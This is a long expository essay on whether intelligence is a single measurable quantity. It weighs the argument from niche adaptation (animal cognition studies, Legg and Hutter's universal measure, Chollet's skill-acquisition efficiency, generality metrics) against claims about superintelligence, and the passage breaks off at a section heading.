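# Is intelligence one quantity? The argument from niche adaptation and what it means for superintelligence

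## The argument from niches, and who makes it

The argument from niche adaptation is an objection to treating intelligence as a single quantity. Its supporters hold that a mind is a collection of abilities, each suited to the way of life in which it evolved, and that when two minds are different enough, there is no definite answer to which is more intelligent. The core of the argument comes from disputes over animal learning in the 1960s and 1970s. In the 2010s, writers on technology began using it against the forecast that engineers will one day build a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence in 2014 as a system that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive domains of interest.

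A niche is the set of problems, resources and dangers that a species faces in its way of life. Desert ants, for instance, forage on ground with hardly any landmarks. On the way out, an ant keeps a running record of how far it has walked and in which direction, and it uses this record to find its way home. Biologists call this path integration. It is an adaptive specialisation, an ability that natural selection has shaped for a particular demand of a niche. It is also domain-specific, which means it works on only one kind of problem. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) use the ant as an example and point out that the same method would do very badly in a forest, where obstacles block the direct route and landmarks are plentiful. A domain-general ability, by contrast, works on many unrelated kinds of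 problem. The usual candidate is the capacity to learn that one event regularly follows another, which an animal can apply to food, predators and rivals.

Few authors state every step of the argument. Pieced together from several of them, it runs as follows:

1. Natural selection builds abilities to meet the demands of a niche.
2. Minds, human minds included, are therefore collections of specialised abilities.
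3. Abilities that vary independently of one another cannot go on one scale without arbitrary weights.
4. So "more intelligent" has no definite meaning across species or machines.
5. Arguments for superintelligence need such a scale.

If all five premises hold, the arguments for superintelligence fail. But the inference in premise 2 is open to doubt, because selection in a changeable niche might produce a general learner. Premise 3 assumes that specialised abilities vary independently. If they rise and fall together, most choices of weights will give the same ranking. Premise 5 is a claim about other people's reasoning, so evidence about animals such as ants can't settle it.

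### Biologists and psychologists

The oldest part of the argument is an attack on the idea that species can be ranked on a single scale. Aristotle ranked living things from plants through the lower and higher animals up to humans, and his *scala naturae* persisted after Darwin as a "phylogenetic scale" on which psychologists placed the species they tested. In the 1960s the psychologist M. E. Bitterman and his colleagues gave goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys a set of learning problems. In one of these, serial reversal, the animal learns that one of two options brings a reward. The experimenter then switches the reward back and forth between the options to test whether the animal gets quicker at adjusting. Rats got quicker, but goldfish did not, according to early results that Bitterman later retracted. Turtles behaved like rats on spatial versions of the problems and like fish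 on visual ones. Bitterman took this pattern as a sign that new abilities appear higher up the scale.

*The comparative psychology of intelligence* (Macphail, 1987) recounts a 1969 reply by William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell. They objected that evolution is a branching tree with every living species at the tip of a branch, so there is no scale from lower to higher animals, and a rat is not higher than a goldfish. Goldfish, turtles and rats also do not form a line of descent, so comparing their scores cannot reveal how intelligence evolved.

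Macphail, himself a comparative psychologist, thinks these criticisms were justified, and it is hard to disagree. But later writers have drawn more from them than they establish. Hodos and Campbell denied that living species can be ranked by ancestry, which leaves open whether they can be ranked by ability. A cheetah is faster than a tortoise, even though both have been evolving for equally long since their last common ancestor. Macphail similarly says that it would be reasonable to call one species more intelligent than another if it could solve a wider range of problems, even if the two had evolved along quite different paths. Greenberg, a psychologist at Wichita State University, answered Campbell and Hodos more directly and defended a modified scale of levels of complexity as a useful guide for the field.

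Premises 1 and 2 have a separate source. In 1971 the psychologist Robert Lockard wrote that what his colleagues had been testing as problem-solving ability now looked like "an aggregate of special abilities", each evolved in response to some ecological problem. Tooby and Cosmides (1989), in *Adaptation versus Phylogeny*, describe the same shift from the perspective of evolutionary psychology. They write that comparative psychology began as a search for mental continuities between humans and other animals, while ethologists and behavioural ecologists put far more weight on "niche-differentiated mental abilities". Bitterman dismissed this view and complained of "unlikely prophets armed with a few half-digested findings".

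Macphail gave the more useful answer. Whether species share any problem-solving mechanisms is a question of fact, and a difference between two niches does not by itself imply a difference between the mechanisms. He also argued that, because experiments had failed to demonstrate any difference in intellect among nonhuman vertebrates, researchers should assume there is none until somebody finds one. He attributed human superiority to language. His explanation for the sameness directly challenges the step from premise 1 to premise 2. Every niche contains causes and effects, so a mechanism that detects causal links by forming associations would be useful in all of them. On that account, natural selection would produce a general ability even while adapting each species to its own niche.

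The primatologist Frans de Waal brought the niche view to a wide readership in *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart Animals Are?* (2016). He writes that abstract thought and language are only one way to survive, and that ants and termites, which rely on tight coordination, may have done better by numbers and biomass. Scientific American's *Making the Case That Animals Are Impressively Smart* reports that he prefers the term "evolutionary cognition" to "animal intelligence", and that he thinks it unfair to ask whether a squirrel can count to ten when counting plays no part in its life. A writer in The Independent concluded from this kind of argument that comparing intelligence across species is rather pointless.

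That is premise 4, and de Waal's examples don't quite establish it. In one, gibbons failed to rake in a banana with a stick, while chimpanzees and some monkeys managed it at once. Researchers considered gibbons backward until the primatologist Benjamin Beck noticed that their long hooked hands, good for swinging from branches, are bad at picking things up from a flat surface. When he raised the apparatus to shoulder height, the gibbons solved the problems. The example shows the importance of fair testing, and comparing the species made sense once the test was fair.

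Alison Gopnik, who studies how children learn, goes further than de Waal and says that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural. Her main reason is that a mind that is good at exploring, as a young child's is, is worse at pursuing known goals efficiently. Human development handles this trade-off by giving the two jobs to different stages of life. Her claim is stronger than saying that there are many abilities, because it implies that a gain in one ability brings a loss in another. Her work on children alone cannot show how far such trade-offs extend to other abilities.

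Steven Pinker addresses more of the argument than the other psychologists here. *How the Mind Works* (1997) describes the mind as a system of organs of computation that natural selection designed for the problems of a foraging life, which combines premises 1 and 2. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he turned to AI and called it a fallacy to think of intelligence as a boundless continuum of power, on which one could ask when machines will pass the human level. He also accepts that intelligence tests measure something real and stable in people. These views are consistent, because a single number might describe the differences between members of one species and still be useless for comparing that species with another.

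In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam rely on this distinction. They regard intelligence as a label people apply to a mix of independent traits that helped human ancestors thrive. They note that in children, skilful tool use develops together with planning, number and impulse control, so seeing one trait is good evidence for the rest. But it is a mistake to infer the same set of traits from a sea otter's tool use. "Independent" is therefore too strong a word for the human case, and premise 3 has to be the claim that a species can have one of these traits without the others. They conclude that the search for artificial general intelligence misses the point.

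None of this is a consensus view among biologists. According to *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025), which is critical of the mainstream, the dominant approach in comparative psychology still assumes general capacities that vary continuously across the tree of life, and some researchers now treat specific skills as parts of one general intelligence, by explicit analogy with differences between people.

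### Technologists and philosophers

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the magazine *Wired*, published the best-known popular version of the argument in 2017, in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* on The Technium. The first of his five "heresies" combines premises 3 and 4 by claiming that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He names eight animals, including the octopus, the gorilla and the parrot, and asks for a ranking from least to most intelligent. Nobody has a measurement that would produce one. Squirrels, he says, remember where they buried several thousand acorns, which no human could match, but they are dim in other ways. Machines are already uneven in the same way, since a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic and can do nothing else.

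Kelly borrows openly from the attack on the ladder. He writes that every living species is equally evolved, bacteria and cockroaches as much as humans, and that "likewise, there is no ladder of intelligence". The analogy is weak because, as with Hodos and Campbell, equal time spent evolving does not imply equal or incomparable abilities. The challenge with the eight animals is better evidence, but the lack of an agreed measure in 2017 does not prove that no measure is possible. Kelly partly concedes this when he allows that animals might share a general intelligence that nobody can yet measure.

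François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, published an essay the same year arguing against the idea of an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass people in every intellectual activity could design better machines, which would in turn design better ones. Chollet replied that intelligence is situational, because a brain works as part of a system with a body, an environment and a culture. In his view, human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human, just as an octopus's is in the problem of being an octopus, so the brain contains no separate quantity of intelligence that a machine could keep increasing. Yann LeCun, another AI researcher, has since similarly claimed that human intelligence is narrow.

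The neuroscientist Erik Hoel built on Kelly's argument in a July 2017 essay, now on The Intrinsic Perspective. He asks readers to imagine an organism fitter than every existing species in that species' own environment: hardier than a tardigrade, faster to multiply than bacteria, and a better hunter than a pack of orcas. One can define such an organism but not build it, and he thinks the same is true of a mind that is best at every problem. Hoel pictured the AI at the time as a collection of separate systems, such as one to fly a plane and another to filter email. In a later note he stands by the principle but admits that single agents now do very well across multiple tasks, and he expects to see human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime. This is a large concession, because much of the original scepticism was about whether a machine could match the breadth of human intelligence.

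Unlike the biologists, the technologists must also explain why an artificial mind would end up specialised, because Premise 1 is about natural selection and machines have not evolved in niches. Kelly appeals to the engineering maxim that one cannot optimise every dimension at once, Hoel to a mathematical result about search and learning, and Chollet to the dependence of any intelligence on its surroundings. Each of these arguments needs its own support, and the facts about squirrels and ants provide little.

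Two philosophers, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), give the most careful statement of premise 3 in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They argue that producing one number for general intelligence would require dividing cognition into types of task, weighting each type, measuring performance on all of them and combining the results. If one such procedure gives a system a score of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will always give a very different score, and nothing in the world determines which is right. They also use a graph to explain premise 5. A graph of exponential growth in intelligence would have time on one axis and intelligence on the other, but without a linear ordering there is nothing to put on the second axis.

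Chilson and Schwitzgebel reach a milder conclusion than Kelly. They keep the term "general intelligence" for the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, which they treat as a matter of degree along a great many dimensions. They agree that a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any plausible measure, and they claim only that predictions of an intelligence explosion "sometimes" rely on a linear ordering. So one can more or less accept premise 3 and still make some comparisons that premise 4, in its blunt form, would rule out.

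### Realists and pluralists

Oldenburg and colleagues argue that the same disagreement runs through AI research, mostly unstated. They call one side intelligence realists. Realists hold that a single universal process constitutes intelligence in all systems, that science can discover it, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. Their chief example is a definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which gives an agent π the score

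$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} w_\mu V_\mu^\pi$$

Here E is the set of all environments, V is how well the agent does in environment μ, and w is the weight given to that environment. Premise 3 is an objection to w.

Intelligence pluralists deny all three realist claims. They hold that intelligence consists of many processes with no common measure, each of which can be understood only in its own context, and that ranking different systems is impossible or meaningless. When larger models improve smoothly across many tasks, realists see convergence on a general capacity, while pluralists see better performance on particular benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks researchers use to score AI systems. Realists worry most about superintelligence, and pluralists about separate harms in different settings, such as criminal justice and employment.

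Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with this strong form of pluralism. If any strategy that works in its own niche counts as intelligent, then every surviving species qualifies and the word no longer distinguishes anything. The paper's treatment of ants also has a weakness. A realist will say that ants and people both solve the abstract problem of finding a path, but by different means. The pluralist reply in the paper is that ants don't solve this problem and only follow chemical gradients. But the desert ant, which the paper itself uses as an example, calculates its way home from distance and direction, and that looks much like solving a path problem.

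The classification is based on published work, not a survey, so it does not show how many researchers hold each view. Individuals also do not always fit it. Chollet's benchmark of abstract puzzles, ARC, is listed among the realist examples because it is meant to measure general fluid intelligence, but Chollet wrote one of the standard pluralist essays two years before he proposed ARC. The paper allows for intermediate positions, and he may well hold one.

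Different evidence bears on different premises. Studies of animals in their niches test premise 1, and experiments that give the same animals several unrelated tasks test the step to premise 2. Training studies also bear on premise 2. If practising one skill improves quite different ones, the mind is less divided than the premise implies. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because a general ability might exist and not respond to practice. Correlations between human test scores bear on whether abilities vary independently, as premise 3 requires, though only within one species. The scores of AI systems across many benchmarks bear on premises 3 and 4 for machines, where the evidence from animals is weakest. Premise 5 can be checked against the text of the arguments, beginning with the definitions of Good and Bostrom. Defenders of superintelligence point out that these definitions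 compare machines with people activity by activity, with no mention of a scale.

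## What it would mean for intelligence to be one quantity

The argument from niches denies that intelligence is one quantity, and whether it succeeds depends on what that phrase means. It covers at least four claims:

1. Any two minds have a definite order: one is more intelligent than the other, or they are equally intelligent.
2. It is possible to compute a composite score, a single number that comes from weighting and adding a mind's scores on several tasks.
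3. Scores share a common factor. Minds that do well on one task tend to do well on the others, and a single statistical dimension summarises much of the difference between them.
4. One underlying property of each mind causes its good performance.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. People can agree on a ranking, for instance, without having a composite score. A forum post about measuring AI progress, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, gives the example of football. Zidane was better than an average professional, who is better than a child on a playground, but no natural scale of footballing ability shows how large the gaps are. Running speed and height are easy to measure, but there is no agreed way to combine them into a score for footballing ability.

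A composite score without a common factor is even easier to find. Adding a person's height in centimetres to the number of languages they speak gives a score that would rank everybody, though the two traits have little to do with each other.

A common factor also does not require a single cause. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, imagines testing people's physical fitness with sprints, marathons, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws. He expects all the results to correlate, so a statistician would find a general factor of fitness. But fitness seems to emerge from many interdependent things, perhaps including lung capacity, and the correlations would not show that people have a single inner quantity of fitness.

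### Four minds and three tasks

Premises 3 and 4 of the argument are about composite scores and rankings. To see how the two are related, suppose four minds take three tests, each scored out of 100.

| Mind | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Composite, equal weights | Composite, weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 10 | 40.0 | 75.0 |
| B | 30 | 80 | 20 | 43.3 | 34.0 |
| C | 40 | 60 | 95 | 65.0 | 47.5 |
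| D | 95 | 85 | 97 | 92.3 | 94.2 |

Among A, B and C, C comes first and A last when the tasks have equal weights. With a weight of 0.8 on task 1, A comes first and B last. With 0.8 on task 2 instead, B comes first with 69, ahead of C with 61.5. So any of the three can come first, and the scores give us no reason to prefer one set of weights.

Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on how somebody has divided up the tasks. Suppose task 1 is arithmetic, and an examiner splits it into addition, subtraction and multiplication. Each mind scores the same on all three as it did on arithmetic. With equal weights on what are now five tasks, A scores 60 and C scores 55, so A has overtaken C although nobody's abilities have changed.

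D, however, outscores A, B and C on every task, leading A by 5, 65 and 87 points. Its composite must therefore be higher than theirs as long as no weight is negative and at least one is above zero. One system dominates another when it does at least as well on every task considered and better on at least one. Dominance depends only on the order of the scores on each task. If an examiner squares all the scores on task 3, the composites change and the order of A, B and C may change, but D still beats all three.

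Having many dimensions therefore rules out a complete ranking in cases like A, B and C, but still allows some definite comparisons. How many it allows depends on how abilities are correlated. If they vary independently, the chance that one of two randomly chosen minds beats the other on every task is one in four for three tasks and about one in 500 for ten. If minds that are better at one task tend to be better at the others, that outcome is much more common.

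Near-dominance is also fairly robust. If we added a fourth task on which C scores 60 and D scores 50, and kept the original three tasks weighted equally with one another, C would overtake D only when the new task counted for more than 73% of the total. Anyone defending that weighting would need a reason to think that one task matters nearly three times as much as the other three combined.

### Is every choice of weights arbitrary?

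Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that any one way of weighting tasks is right, and they think minds are generally more like A, B and C. They consider a formula that penalises severe incompetence, so that massive success at one type of task could not produce a high overall score, but somebody would still have to decide which tasks are important and how heavy the penalty should be.

They also doubt that there is a principled way to choose the list of tasks. Identifying the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered scene takes extremely complex processing, and grasping with five fingers takes intelligence too. If a measure combines these abilities with verbal puzzles, it is hard to see what makes the combination a single thing. If it leaves them out, it omits a large part of most people's cognition. Using human abilities as the standard shortens the list, but a spelling test would be unfair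 to apes, and the list would exclude abilities humans lack, such as detecting electrical fields in water. On their view, a measure designed not to favour any species will leave many different weightings equally plausible.

This is convincing for A, B and C, but not for D, which dominates them. D's composite could be anywhere from 85 to 97 depending on the weights, but no weights would put it below the others. Their argument therefore counts against a complete ranking and precise scores, but it does not show that all comparisons between unlike minds are meaningless. They do expect people to keep some advantages over machines as long as the two have different architectures, but that is a forecast about what engineers will build, and the difficulty of choosing weights does not support it.

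Strongly correlated abilities are another exception. Suppose a large population takes the three tests, with scores equally spread on each. If the tests don't correlate at all, a composite with equal weights correlates at 0.71 with one weighted 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so changing the weights changes many people's ranks. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.8, the two composites correlate at 0.96, and the choice of weights hardly matters. This is why "fitter" is a useful word for people even though some are better at sprinting and others at swimming.

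Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this, saying that a single scale would lose a huge amount of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. Part of their case therefore depends on measuring those correlations, which they think are weak across species and, to some degree, within them.

Their side can fairly reply, though, that a correlation found in humans may not hold for other minds, as with Desmond and Haslam's sea otter. People who are good at solving puzzles may also have a wider set of abilities, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that this is no reason to expect the same abilities in a language model that scores high on an intelligence test.

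Even a complete and undisputed ranking would not be enough for some arguments about AI. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains that a graph of exploding intelligence needs more than a linear ordering on its vertical axis. Saying that progress is speeding up requires a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, as degrees are on a thermometer. Saying that a system is twice as capable, or that capability is growing exponentially, also requires a true zero. Benchmark scores usually support only the weaker claim that one system is better than another. The post makes a similar criticism of IQ and the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite for AI systems, because modelling assumptions determine the size of their units.

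### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

The most developed attempt to choose the weights on principle comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is the one that appeared earlier with an unspecified weight w, which they fill in as follows:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

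Its terms have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and gives its next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ is an environment. At every step it gives the agent an observation and a reward. In one of their examples the environment tosses two coins, and the agent wins them by guessing how many will land heads.
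- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which means the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- 2 to the power −K(μ) is the weight. Every extra bit of program halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

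There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Someone who sees the series 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10 next, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Their weights benefit agents that reason this way. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

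The measure gives sensible results in some easy cases. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because the rules of chess take a long program to describe and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learner that records which actions brought rewards and usually repeats the best ones scores higher. AIXI scores highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every environment in the set, weighs each by its simplicity and its fit with past observations, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

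Humans would not necessarily score near the top of Legg and Hutter's measure. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and wonder whether some machine learning algorithms might compare quite well with us. This is hard to test by experiment because no program can calculate K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore warn in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

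The deeper problem is that the weights depend on the reference machine, because a program that is short on one computer may be long on another. A standard theorem shows that switching machines changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits. That change matters little when measuring the complexity of a very long string, but K is an exponent in the formula, so a change of 20 bits multiplies or divides a weight by about a million. Legg and Hutter admitted that agents' relative scores could change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

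Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI, the best possible agent on one reference machine, can score almost zero on another. Their proof uses an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to no reward for ever, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever. Some reference machine gives this environment nearly all of the total weight. The resulting measure still includes every computable environment, but AIXI scores almost zero and any agent that starts differently scores close to the maximum. By a related construction, any rule that a computer can follow, even doing nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score on some machine.

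Leike and Hutter conclude that this kind of intelligence score is "entirely subjective". Mathematically, that is fair, since nothing in the definition excludes the rigged machines. It is less well supported for sensible comparisons, because they themselves say that we should regard some of the machines in their proofs as unnatural, and they don't show that natural ones would give different rankings of Deep Blue and the crude learner. But nobody has managed to define "natural". One attempt gave each machine a probability according to how briefly others could simulate it, but the calculation has no stable solution. Another idea is to allow only machines that are easy to translate to and from a standard one, but then somebody has to choose the standard.

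In the same paper, Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. If two agents ever choose different actions, there is an environment that rewards the first agent's choice forever and punishes the second's. D's lead would therefore disappear if the list of tasks included every conceivable one. A claim that one mind dominates another is always relative to a list of tasks, and it is interesting only if the list contains tasks that matter.

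### Chollet and the efficiency of learning

Chollet thinks the choice of tasks should be explicit. He rejects the idea of a single absolute scale and cites Legg and Hutter's measure as an example of this mistake. His formal framework includes a function that assigns a value to skill at each task. To measure human-like intelligence, the function gives high values to tasks that matter to people and no value to tasks irrelevant to human life. He acknowledges that this frame of reference is subjective. Chollet more or less agrees with Premise 3, that a composite needs arbitrary weights, but he does not think this makes measurement pointless.

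His other departure is in what he measures. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, after taking three things into account:

- priors, the knowledge built into the system;
- experience, the amount of practice it has had;
- generalisation difficulty, which is roughly how far the test situations differ from what the system has already met.

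If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same practice on tasks not revealed in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough data. Chollet's example is a table that stores a good action for each of a dense sample of situations in a video game. In a new situation, the action stored for the nearest situation is used. With unlimited data, the table could master any video game, but it would have almost no ability to handle anything else.

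The two definitions do conflict here. Leike and Hutter note that an agent could do well on the universal measure by memorising AIXI's actions for enough of the early steps. On Chollet's account, that agent would be an extreme case of performance from built-in knowledge, and its score would be no evidence of intelligence. His account is better for judging how a system will cope with something new, but the system's skills matter more for what it can do now, and a slow learner with an enormous amount of training may still outperform people. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, reaches a similar compromise. It expresses doubt that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to the efficiency of acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it.

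As in his 2017 essay, Chollet regards human intelligence as specialised, and here he gives examples from puzzles. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a plane, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They can solve packing puzzles in two dimensions and, less well, in three, but effectively cannot solve them in four. Still, he thinks evolution selected for adaptability, which is why humans, who evolved on the savanna, can learn the piano and linear algebra.

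He writes that we may build systems that generalise better than humans over human tasks, or that cover a wider range of tasks, and that such systems would have intelligence beyond that of humans. So one can consistently reject a universal scale and accept that superhuman intelligence is possible. If Premise 4 means only that no universal scale exists, it does not rule out superhuman intelligence.

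### Separating generality from capability

"General intelligence" can mean being able to solve hard problems or being able to solve many kinds of problem, and a composite score mixes the two. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, measure them separately. They plot a system's success rate, ψ(h), against the difficulty of the problems, h. Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve. Generality, Γ, is the reciprocal of a quantity they call spread, S:

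$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh \qquad S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2} \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

Suppose one system solves every problem up to difficulty 5 and none beyond it, on a test with difficulties from 0 to 10. Another solves half of the problems at every level. Both have a capability of 5. The first has a spread of zero, which makes its generality infinite, while the second has a spread of 5 and a generality of 0.2. The second system is the specialist, because it solves some very hard problems but fails at easy ones of other kinds.

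Under this approach, if two systems both have maximum generality, the more capable one dominates the other because it solves everything the other solves. If their capabilities are the same, they are equal. Perfectly general minds could therefore be ranked completely without anybody choosing weights for different subjects. Real minds are not perfectly general, but the closer they come to it, the less their ranking should depend on weights.

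Generality in this sense also differs from a common factor. A common factor describes how scores vary across a population, so it doesn't measure how general any one member is. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 23 maze puzzles to 496 people and found that no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variance. Yet some individuals were very general, solving nearly everything up to a certain difficulty and little above it. Capability and generality were almost uncorrelated across the group (r = 0.03).

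In another test, 48 people and 12 computer programs had to continue series of letters or fill in the gaps. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions were highly capable but less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that fitted this pattern but failed at easier ones that did not. These results show that capability and generality don't always rise together, but each test contained only one kind of problem. A system that is general across mazes may not be general across navigation, language and social life.

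The method also needs a measure of difficulty, and choosing one is again partly arbitrary. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers by their petal and sepal measurements, using two reasonable measures of difficulty for the same 150 flowers. When they rated a flower's difficulty by how many similar flowers belonged to other species, a neural network was the most capable program. When they rated it by how many conditions a decision tree needed to classify the flower, the most capable was a linear discriminant, a much simpler statistical method. Choosing a measure is even harder across species. A bat easily interprets echoes that mean nothing to a person, so a scale based on what people find difficult would make the bat's abilities look narrow and erratic.

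## Abilities fitted to a way of life in animals

A bat's sonar plainly suits its way of life. With memory and learning the fit is less obvious, and it is easy to think up a use for any ability an animal happens to have. So premise 1, that natural selection builds abilities to meet the demands of a niche, needs cases that pass a stricter test. A good case for an adaptive specialisation has three parts:

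1. A demand of the niche. The species' way of life must call for the ability, and biologists should be able to name the demand before they see any test scores.
2. A difference between related species. A species that faces the demand should do better than close relatives that face it less. Close relatives share most of their anatomy, senses and history, which leaves fewer other explanations.
3. A difference confined to the relevant task. If the species does better at everything, it may just be a better learner, or hungrier, or calmer in captivity.

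### Food-storing birds

Four species of corvid, the family that includes crows, depend on stored food to different degrees. Clark's nutcracker hides tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn, in thousands of scattered places, and lives on them through winter and spring. Pinyon jays also depend heavily on stored seeds, though somewhat less. Scrub jays store less food and can manage without it. Biologists know less about the habits of Mexican jays, which are close relatives of scrub jays.

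Kamil, Balda and Olson (1994), in *Performance of Four Seed-Caching Corvid Species in the Radial-Arm Maze Analog*, tested six birds of each species in a room with a circle of 12 holes in the floor. At the start of a session, four holes were open, and the bird dug a reward out of the sand in each. It then left the room for five minutes. When it came back, eight holes were open and only the four new ones contained food, so the bird had to remember which holes it had already visited and avoid them. A bird choosing at random would get half of its first four choices right on average.

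The four species started at about the same level. Over 60 sessions the nutcrackers and pinyon jays came to outscore the scrub jays and Mexican jays, and the nutcrackers reached 80% accuracy sooner than either of those species. However, the pinyon jays' final scores did not differ significantly from those of the scrub jays.

The experimenters then made the birds wait longer. When they raised the delay in steps from 30 to 210 minutes, the species differed as before. But when they used delays of 5, 60, 180 and 300 minutes in random order, the species differed only at 5 and 60 minutes. After 24 hours, every species scored close to chance. The nutcrackers scored significantly above chance in the second half of the 24-hour experiment, with 54.2% correct, but this was one of eight comparisons and could easily be luck.

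This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect from their niche, since a bird that digs up seeds months after hiding them should have its biggest advantage after long delays. Kamil and colleagues suggest that the two seed-dependent species take in locations better at first but, in this task, forget them faster. They also cite an earlier experiment in which Olson tested nutcrackers and scrub jays in an operant chamber, a box in which an animal responds to signals for food. The nutcrackers' lead there appeared only when the delays were long. Perhaps "spatial memory" is several processes, such as noticing a location, storing it and retaining it, and different tasks depend more heavily on different ones. This explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results.

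On some tasks the nutcrackers have no advantage. Gibson and Kamil (2005), in *The fine-grained spatial abilities of three seed-caching corvids*, had birds judge the distance between two landmarks on a screen. Nutcrackers, pinyon jays and scrub jays could all detect a difference of 20 mm, but the nutcrackers discriminated less sharply than the other two. This supports the case for specialisation, because it suggests that the nutcrackers' better memory does not come from finer perception. A result from Gould-Beierle (2000), in *A comparison of four corvid species*, is harder to explain by specialisation. In another open-room maze, pinyon jays and scrub jays both did better than nutcrackers, and better than jackdaws, which do not store food.

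The third criterion requires a task on which food-storers should not win. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (Bastos and Taylor, 2020) cites a suitable comparison, in which corvids that store food did better than corvids that don't on a spatial task, but the two groups performed similarly on a colour task. But the paper also reports that pinyon jays beat both scrub jays and nutcrackers at reversal learning, with colours as well as with locations, and connects this to social life, because pinyon jays live in flocks of up to 500. So a different feature of the niche predicts a different ranking of the same three species. With few species and many features to choose from, one can nearly always find a feature that matches the scores, so it matters that researchers name the demand in advance.

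Studies of the brain give some support for a link between food storing and spatial memory. According to *Adding the neuro to cognition*, damage to the hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory, specifically harmed chickadees' ability to retrieve food they had stored, and the size of the region varies across species with food storing. However, pinyon jays have a smaller hippocampus than nutcrackers and do about as well in the maze. *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* describes early comparisons of storing and non-storing species as equivocal and favors comparisons within a species, where differences in body shape are less likely to confuse the result.

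The comparison of nutcrackers with scrub jays is still fairly good evidence that abilities are fitted to a way of life. Nutcrackers depend more on stored food, have a larger hippocampus, and have done better at recovering seeds, at operant chamber tasks, and in at least one maze. Finer comparisons, such as that between nutcrackers and pinyon jays, don't yet show much.

### Which cues rats connect with illness

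Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, gave rats sweet water and set a light and a noise to come on whenever the animals licked the spout. They then gave some rats an electric shock and made others ill, for instance with X-rays. Later they tested the sweet taste separately from the light and noise. Rats that had been shocked avoided water that came with the light and noise but still drank the sweet water, while rats that had been ill did the reverse. This result conflicted with the assumption, held by many psychologists in the 1960s, that an animal could learn to connect almost any signal with almost any outcome.

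The crossed pattern makes the experiment persuasive. The rats learned to avoid the light and noise after a shock, so they must have noticed them. They learned to avoid the taste after illness, so illness was a strong enough punishment. Neither the cues nor the punishments alone can explain the result, so it must depend on how the rats pair them.

Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper. One referee said there were too many treatments and another said too few. Garcia and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets, using size and taste as cues, and got the same pattern. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* concedes that the 1966 experiment lacked important controls but reports that later research supplied them.

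Rats can also learn to avoid a taste when the illness comes hours later, whereas most kinds of learning need the two events to be close together. This makes sense as a response to a demand, because poisons often act slowly and taste is a better guide to them than noise. The effect is also specific to one kind of problem. But the experiment did not compare species, so it does not test the second criterion, and the ability is not unique to rats. *Another Example of Conditioned Taste Aversion* describes the same kind of learning in snails, and almost any animal that eats a varied diet has to avoid poison. A learning ability can therefore be specific to a domain without being specific to one species' niche. The argument from niches needs both to explain why different species' minds are hard to compare.

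### Ayumu and the students

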